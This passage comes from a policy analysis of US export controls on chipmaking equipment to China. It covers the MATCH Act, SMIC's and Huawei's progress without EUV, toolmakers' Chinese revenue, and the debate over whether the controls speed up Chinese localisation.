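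US officials also changed their minds about how far ahead of China the United States needed to be in chips. The goal had been to stay a couple of generations ahead, but in September 2022 Sullivan said that this was no longer enough and that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Carnegie explains that a large number of older chips could soon match the computing power of the newest ones for training AI, if the buyer could get around the limits on energy and cost. Officials expected China to get around those limits. Khan and Flynn had relied on the opposite assumption, that old chips would be too slow and expensive for China to compete.

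CSET's research on equipment controls still helped the NSC defend the chip ban to the Treasury. If China could not build the machines, as CSET and the commission had both argued, a chip ban would do little to help Chinese fabs. This defence depended on the equipment controls working quickly, but Chinese fabs could still use the machines they had already bought and buy more for older nodes.

Biden sided with the NSC. According to Carnegie, he thought it common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. Chhabra later said in a ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, that the American advantage depended on controlling chipmaking technology until China could make its own. His reasoning is close to that of the 2020 paper, but he treated China's dependence as a temporary opportunity, whereas Khan and Flynn had hoped to maintain it.

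### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill from April 2026, is the closest Congress has come to the 2020 proposal. It targets the immersion DUV machines that earlier rules still allowed to be sold, and it covers servicing. The Dutch technology news site IO+ reported in *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) that the bill would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China and put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk.

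Allied governments would have 150 days to align their controls with US controls. This is the main difference from Khan and Flynn's plan, which relied on the allies' consent. A deadline might end years of slow bargaining, and the threat is credible because ASML needs American technology. But the Dutch government would then be enforcing US policy against the most valuable company in its chip industry.

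In November 2026 the Dutch government rejected the bill. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported that the government objected because of both national sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reported that the government considered such US control over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners. The European Union has also objected.

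The bill's progress in Congress is linked to the annual defence bill's. In early December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the bill affecting ASML might have to wait until the following year.

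## Have the equipment controls kept China dependent, and what have they cost?

Khan and Flynn predicted that China could not develop or maintain advanced fabs without foreign machines, and that toolmakers would lose little by refusing to sell to it. By late 2026, Chinese fabs were still making roughly 7 nm-class chips in small numbers, and the toolmakers were prospering. But these outcomes are a poor test of either forecast, because China spent more on foreign equipment after the 2022 controls than before them.

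### What China makes without EUV

SMIC was already selling 7 nm chips in 2022 and has advanced only slowly since. In *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, Lee (2026) reported on a teardown of Huawei's best phone processor. The teardown showed that SMIC had packed the transistors more tightly than before, but its process was still in the 7 nm class and much less efficient than foreign rivals' processes.

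SMIC is also working on a 5 nm process. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that this process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent. SMIC's yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, may be as low as 20%.

These figures reflect the lack of EUV machines. A modern 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a fab that has only immersion machines must repeat the dozen or so most critical ones two to four times. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese fabs therefore need one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. Each extra exposure also adds another chance of ruining the chip. Khan and Flynn expected an EUV ban to stop China at 7 nm. This has held up well as a forecast of what is profitable, but 7 nm is not a hard limit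 because SMIC and Huawei have been willing to absorb the losses.

Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei made in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The US House's bipartisan Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party collected several of them that year. The US government thought Huawei was making no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips within China, while another analysis put the total at 800,000. Much of the gap probably reflects where the silicon was made. According to the American Enterprise Institute, most of the 800,000 used dies (the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) that TSMC had made before US sanctions took effect, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how much Chinese fabs can produce.

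That stockpile is running out, which makes 2026 more informative. The Institute for Progress estimated that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips during the year, against about 6.89 million from the United States. Huawei's output would then be between 0.9% and 2.3% of America's. (The number of actual Huawei chips would be higher, because each is much weaker than a B300.)

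Huawei's target for 2026 was 1.6 million dies, and a shortage of immersion machines is unlikely to keep it from reaching that number. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese companies bought about 90 of these machines from ASML in 2024 alone, enough to process several million wafers at 7 nm. That capacity figure is generous, since it assumes that the machines never stop and that nobody uses them for other chips. But if a wafer holds 60 AI dies and only 20% of them work, Huawei would need about 133,000 wafers, a small fraction of that capacity.

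Something else must be scarce, and one candidate is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. In the analysis behind the 800,000 figure, projected output falls to about 300,000 in 2026 if memory remains a bottleneck. SMIC's 7 nm production capacity is also short, and Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, called this a more immediate constraint on China than its ability to design chips.

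SMIC's finances look much better than its technology. In the spring of 2026, it had its first $3 billion quarter, with 93.7% of its capacity in use (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Revenue rose to $3.19 billion in the third quarter, and 90.8% of it came from China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). But SMIC attributed its better-than-expected sales to products such as controllers and specialty memory, which do not require an advanced node.

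### The machines China went on buying

Khan and Flynn forecast what would happen if China could no longer buy the machines. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained sales figures from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron, and found that the five companies still sold China $38 billion of equipment and services in 2024. This was 66% more than in 2022 and 39% of their worldwide revenue.

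Five companies that Washington was trying to restrict, including SMIC, were among every toolmaker's top 30 Chinese customers between 2022 and 2024. The committee did not accuse the toolmakers of breaking the law. BIS had licensed some of the sales to SMIC, and it did not list some of the other companies until December 2024. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, whose governments had looser rules, greatly increased their revenue from restricted companies as the controls on American toolmakers tightened.

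SMIC makes its 7 nm chips with imported machines, so they do not refute the first forecast. China's low output does not confirm it either, because nobody knows how much lower output would be under the full ban.

China's chipmakers are much stronger in older chips than in advanced ones, which is some evidence that the controls have worked. According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, China now has about half of the world's capacity at older nodes, for which it could still buy most machines. Its companies' share of the market for advanced logic chips is still in the low single digits, and the House committee found that their capacity to make those chips had grown little since the restrictions began. Advanced chips would be harder to make even without the controls, so the controls don't explain the whole difference.

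The American Enterprise Institute reports that immersion lithography machines need specialist maintenance about every six months and that ASML often provides it in China. If Chinese fabs already have more of these machines than they need to make AI chips, a ban on servicing would hurt them sooner than a ban on new sales.

### China's own machines

Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has grown, but it is hard to tell by how much. CSIS's Gregory Allen calculated that they supplied 9.6% of the equipment that fabs in China bought in 2023, while the research firm Bernstein put the figure at 15%. The House committee gives 14%, up from 6% in 2020. In CSIS's paper on localisation, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell report that the share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025.

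A jump from 15% or less to 25% seems too large for a single year, and some of it probably comes from different ways of counting. The rise from 2024 to 2025 is more credible because both numbers appear to belong to one series. Shivakumar and colleagues add that the 2025 figure beat an official target of 30%, but the 2015 roadmap set that target for equipment at 20 to 14 nm, and they think the recent gains were mostly at older nodes. Chinese companies do best in etching and thin-film deposition, where they have 40% of the home market.

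China is much further behind in lithography. Reuters reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*, which The Straits Times carried in July 2026, that a little-known state company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun to produce immersion DUV machines. The company had absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei, and planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines in 2024.

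Reuters expected the machines to be delivered later in the year, but a day after its report, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) said the first five had already reached fabs for testing. Either way, China missed its 2025 deadline for producing such machines by only about a year. The tests matter more than the delivery date because, as JP Morgan analysts pointed out, a fab needs machines that stay fast, precise and reliable over thousands of wafers. Reuters's source said Aishengna's were still far from matching ASML's.

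*'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reports that in June the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would not have immersion machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. It treats the July news of Aishengna's progress as an embarrassment for the forecasters, but five machines are not commercial scale, so the forecast could still be right.

A Chinese lithography machine may also depend on foreign supplies. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, reported that Chinese companies had less than 1% of the market for the photoresist used in immersion lithography. China also has no company that matches Zeiss, the German company that makes all of ASML's lenses and mirrors. In November, SMEE claimed that over 90% of the key components in its lithography machines for fabs were Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's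 lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). But the rest could include the parts that are hardest to replace.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine, although it was years from production. Former ASML engineers reportedly built it in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, using parts from old ASML machines found on the second-hand market. This counts against Khan and Flynn's premise that China could not learn toolmaking by hiring engineers. The premise may still hold for production in quantity, because a prototype built by a small group of recruits with salvaged parts may not lead to a machine that China can mass-produce.

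### What the toolmakers lost

Until 2024 the toolmakers lost very little, mainly because they kept their Chinese customers. Allen found that the three big American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. ASML, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, a Japanese maker of testing equipment, also did better in China than in the rest of the world.

Allen attributes this to stockpiling by Chinese fabs. The US government had said it would update the controls every year, so the fabs bought machines while they still could. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and the Dutch toolmaker ASM told investors that Chinese purchases would probably fall while customers absorbed what they had already bought. Many machines had apparently not been installed yet. Some of the revenue in these years therefore came from purchases that fabs would otherwise have made later.

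ASML's results for 2026 are a better test of whether a toolmaker can replace Chinese buyers. China provided more than a third of its revenue in 2024, but only about 16% in the first half of 2026. The company expected about 20% for the whole year (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Its total sales were on course for €44 billion to €45 billion, about 36% more than in 2025 (金融界, 2026, *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高*). That would put Chinese sales at about €9 billion, compared with nearly $12 billion in 2024. So Chinese sales fell somewhat, but China's share fell much more because AI companies' demand for chips had increased orders everywhere else.

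ASML's profits rose too. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported a third-quarter profit of €5 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier. ASML planned to raise its production capacity for immersion DUV and standard EUV machines by about 30% in 2027, but customers wanted more and expected the shortage to last until at least 2028.

The shortage of immersion machines matters because the MATCH Act would stop ASML from selling them to China. In 2024 Allen noted that chipmakers elsewhere were reluctant to build fabs for older nodes because they feared Chinese overcapacity, which left China as the main buyer of older tools. ASML might have struggled to find other customers then, but it probably could find them in 2026. Khan and Flynn's second forecast looks right for ASML during an AI boom, which they did not predict, but less certain for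 an ordinary year.

Executives have often agreed with them when talking to investors. ASML's Peter Wennink said excluding China from growth might cause "a temporary hiccup" but would not much change the outlook for 2030. KLA's chief executive said it did not matter much to his company where customers built their fabs. Executives have obvious reasons both to reassure investors and to warn governments that the controls will hurt their companies.

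The United States did lose some manufacturing. Allen calculates that in 2016, American toolmakers' equipment sales to China were 1.1 times the value of all US exports of such equipment to China, so nearly everything they sold there was shipped from the United States. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, so about two-thirds came from factories abroad. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the shift began as a legal way around controls that covered only goods leaving the United States. KLA and Applied Materials have expanded in Singapore, and Lam Research built its largest factory in Malaysia.

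This cost falls on American workers more than on shareholders. To prevent it, an agreement among the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would also have needed the foreign direct product rule, because Singapore and Malaysia would not have been parties to the agreement.

In 2020 the industry warned that controls would deprive it of money for research and lead Chinese customers to design American tools out of their fabs. Revenue kept growing, so the first warning has not visibly come true, but the second has, at least in part. Chinese customers now require some suppliers to ship from outside the United States and to keep US citizens out of their supply chains. Toolmakers told CSIS in 2025 that their Chinese sales were still rising, but significantly more slowly than they would without these requirements. They have an interest in saying so, but the House committee's finding that foreign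 toolmakers gained business with restricted companies is consistent with their claim.

### Do the controls speed up localisation?

Many critics think the controls are defeating their own purpose. Shivakumar and colleagues argue that Beijing pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy Chinese products, but the companies resisted because foreign ones were better. A fab manager who chose an untried local machine risked ruining wafers and gained nothing. After 2022, the manager also had to worry about losing foreign suppliers. On this view, the controls gave companies their own reason to buy Chinese tools, and Chinese toolmakers got orders and practice they had never had before.

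ASML makes a narrower version of this argument. In October 2026 its finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines. Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026) reported that he hoped American politicians would come to see the bill as a bad idea after the midterm elections.

At about the same time, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Chinese lithography companies were no competitive threat because they had made little progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). The two statements are compatible if Chinese companies lack motivation because their customers can still buy from ASML. But China seems unlikely to lack motivation, since the state set up Aishengna in 2023 with seven billion yuan of registered capital and Xi Jinping treats chip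 self-sufficiency as one of his highest priorities.

Allen first replies that localisation was Chinese policy well before the controls, and that a 2006 plan already called for self-sufficiency in chips. He then points to industries without controls. The United States did not restrict the machines used to make solar cells, and China now dominates production of both the cells and the machines. In electric cars, Tesla trained Chinese suppliers that later served its competitors. Selling to China did not prevent localisation in either industry, and in electric cars it clearly helped.

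He also collected the research spending of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. It grew very fast from 2015, but the growth rate fell somewhat after 2021. If the 2022 controls had set off a boom in Chinese toolmaking, one might have expected the rate to rise. Allen suggests that the early controls of 2018 to 2020 had already made China about as determined as it could be, while the later ones also cut its toolmakers off from foreign parts and advice.

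Allen accepts that controls can motivate China to replace American suppliers, but he distinguishes wanting to build a machine from being able to. In April 2018 the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American chips, which he says made a "massive" impression on Chinese leaders. In 2019 the memory chipmaker YMTC began replacing its American suppliers, although no significant American controls applied to it yet. The effort occupied more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers.

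Neither side can observe how China would have developed without the controls, so their evidence is weaker than it looks. Shivakumar and colleagues show that localisation sped up after the controls, but it might have done so anyway, because Beijing had been subsidising toolmakers for years and their products were improving. Comparing types of equipment does not solve the problem. China has made the least progress in lithography, where the controls are strictest, which seems to favour Allen. But governments chose to control lithography because it is so difficult to copy, so China might have made little progress there even without controls.

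The solar industry shows that China can localise without being provoked by export controls, but not that controls have no effect. Solar equipment is also simpler than chipmaking equipment, as Allen acknowledges. His research spending figures have more serious problems. Spending growth usually slows as companies get bigger, and he admits that stockpiling of foreign machines may have temporarily reduced demand for Chinese ones. The figures also leave out SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which do not publish theirs.

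Huawei is probably the critics' best example. It has invested in more than 60 Chinese chip companies since 2019, when it was put on the Entity List, and the House Select Committee on the CCP says Huawei's scramble for chips made it the natural leader of China's effort to make its own. One of the teams behind Aishengna's machine came from a start-up affiliated with SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei backs. But Huawei needed Chinese fabs because Washington had stopped it from buying chips from TSMC. It is therefore better evidence that chip controls speed up localisation, as Khan and Flynn had warned, than that equipment controls do.

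Even if the critics are right about the direction of the effect, they still have to show that it outweighs the controls' direct effect. A ban on machines takes away capacity immediately, while Chinese firms must invent a replacement and then mass-produce it. Extra money may not shorten that process much. The House committee suggests that Chinese toolmakers may already have more capital than they can usefully spend.

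Allen thinks partial controls are the worst choice because they give China nearly as much reason to replace foreign tools as a full ban would, while letting it buy most of what it needs in the meantime. The $38 billion of sales in 2024 supports his point about continued purchases. But a full ban would presumably add some urgency to replacing foreign tools for the many ordinary fabs that can still buy most of them, so Dassen's warning about the MATCH Act could be correct even if China was always going to try to replace them.
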